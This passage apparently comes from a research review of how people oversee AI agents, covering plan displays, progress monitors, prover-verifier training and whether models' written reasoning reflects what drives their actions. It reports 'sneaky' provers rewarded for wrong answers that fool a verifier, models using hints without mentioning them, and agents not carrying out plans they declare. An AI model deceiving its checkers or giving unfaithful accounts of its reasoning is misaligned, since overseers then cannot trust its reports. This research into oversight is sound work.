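| Requests about what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Participants' requests that the agent followed, of those the researchers could check | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

The result in the last row may not be due to the layout, because Waypoint also instructs the agent to check each criterion as it works. Participants were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan, but they did not score significantly better on a quiz about the plan and the code. All 32 programs passed the researchers' tests, and so did 16 that agents wrote without a plan. However, the tests were incomplete, and one program passed even though the agent had left out the planned changes to the web and mobile versions.

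*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) supports joint planning by putting the plan in a shared document where the user and the agent can both write and carry out steps. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 13 people repaired plans drawn as networks of subtasks. The plans were slightly better with basic editing tools than with advanced ones, such as tools that automatically merge or split steps, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Participants also checked less as they tired, and later in the session they accepted results that merely looked plausible.

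Even a plan that the user understands may be a poor guide to what the agent will do. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave three language models their own plans and checked whether they carried out every step in order, allowing extra actions in between. The models did so in 12 to 68 percent of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. On one set of web tasks, a model followed 73 percent of its shortest plans but only 6 percent of those with more than ten steps. Some decline is inevitable as plans get longer, but this drop was steeper than a constant chance of error at each step would suggest. An agent that kept to each step 90 percent of the time would complete 73 percent of three-step plans and 31 percent of eleven-step plans.

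### Following the agent's progress

A progress display can show where the agent has departed from its plan, but a full record is tiring to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) compared displays for an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. In an exploratory study, 12 people recognized 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable.

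The researchers then linked the checklist to the full record and tested it with 12 new people. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the ordinary record. They found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record. One likely reason is that the checklist marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the record was wrong. The display made the agent's mistaken belief easier to see but did not show that it was mistaken, much like an arm that moves clearly toward the wrong cup.

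Other displays make it easier to find out what an agent has done. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people correctly answered 93 percent of questions about what an agent had done, compared with 80 percent using an existing display. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a side panel for people to use while they wait for an agent. It lists decisions that the agent has made without being told to, and suggests ideas to explore. The 16 participants spent 13 percent of their waiting time in other browser tabs with the panel, compared with 35 percent without it. Some noticed gaps in their own instructions. Participants felt more involved in the agent's work, but their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7.

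Users don't want to approve every action. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57 percent of developers said they watch an agent's output and intervene when needed. The same share wanted it to pause when instructions are ambiguous, and 65 percent wanted it to check in before changing critical code. A summary of an Anthropic usage study by jc-aiwiki suggests that people shift from approving actions to interrupting them as they gain experience with Anthropic's coding agent. Their use of automatic approval rose from 20 to over 40 percent, and their rate of interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 percent. Intervening this way works only if users can recognize problems while the agent is still running.

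### Text that others can check

Developers can also train a model to write in a way that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this by repeating three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the helpful prover, earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
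3. A "sneaky" prover earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

The sneaky solutions force the verifier to look for real errors, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that withstand that scrutiny. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky ones.

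A model trained to produce solutions that can be checked becomes less accurate than one trained only to give correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this "legibility tax" by keeping the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions so that they can be checked. The method still needs tests with people. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that a text can be coherent from step to step and still omit reasoning that only a strong model could fill in.

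A rewritten solution may not describe how the first model found the answer. This hardly matters for a math problem, because the reader can check the solution itself. But if an agent deletes a user's drafts, the user wants to know why.

### Whether written reasoning reflects what drives the action

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the result. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides faithfulness into three conditions: the reasoning determines the answer, it includes everything in the request that influenced the answer, and changing it would change the answer. Suppose an agent deletes some drafts because a file name contains "delete me", but its reasoning mentions only their age. The reasoning is easy to read, but it fails the second condition.

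A common test of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model uses the hint without mentioning it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that models frequently do this. They can also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. But reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, so an agent's reasoning about a hard problem may be more informative than its account of an easy choice.

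It is less clear how faithfulness changes with model size. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) says early tests found that larger models are generally more faithful, but *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites what appears to be the same work as finding that they are less faithful. The original 2023 paper, by Lanham and colleagues, reports that larger models were less faithful on most of the tasks it studied.

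An agent's stated decision may not follow from its reasoning, and its action may not match that decision. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, examined these two mismatches separately in a poker simulator that has a correct action for every decision. The agents generally did what they said they would do, but their decisions did not always follow from their reasoning. In 13.9 percent of decisions, an agent misapplied a rule it had just stated, nearly always in the more cautious direction. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically reduced this to 6.8 percent. In this game, the stated decision was therefore a better guide to the next action than the reasoning before it.

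Statements about later actions are less reliable. In *CivBench* (2026), agents playing the strategy game Civilization VI wrote down specific intentions, such as founding a second city, and failed to carry out many of them within ten turns. Some plans may have stopped making sense as the game changed, but a user who read only the agent's notes would still have misunderstood what it was doing.

Readers may also overlook flaws in a model's reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning behind it contained errors.
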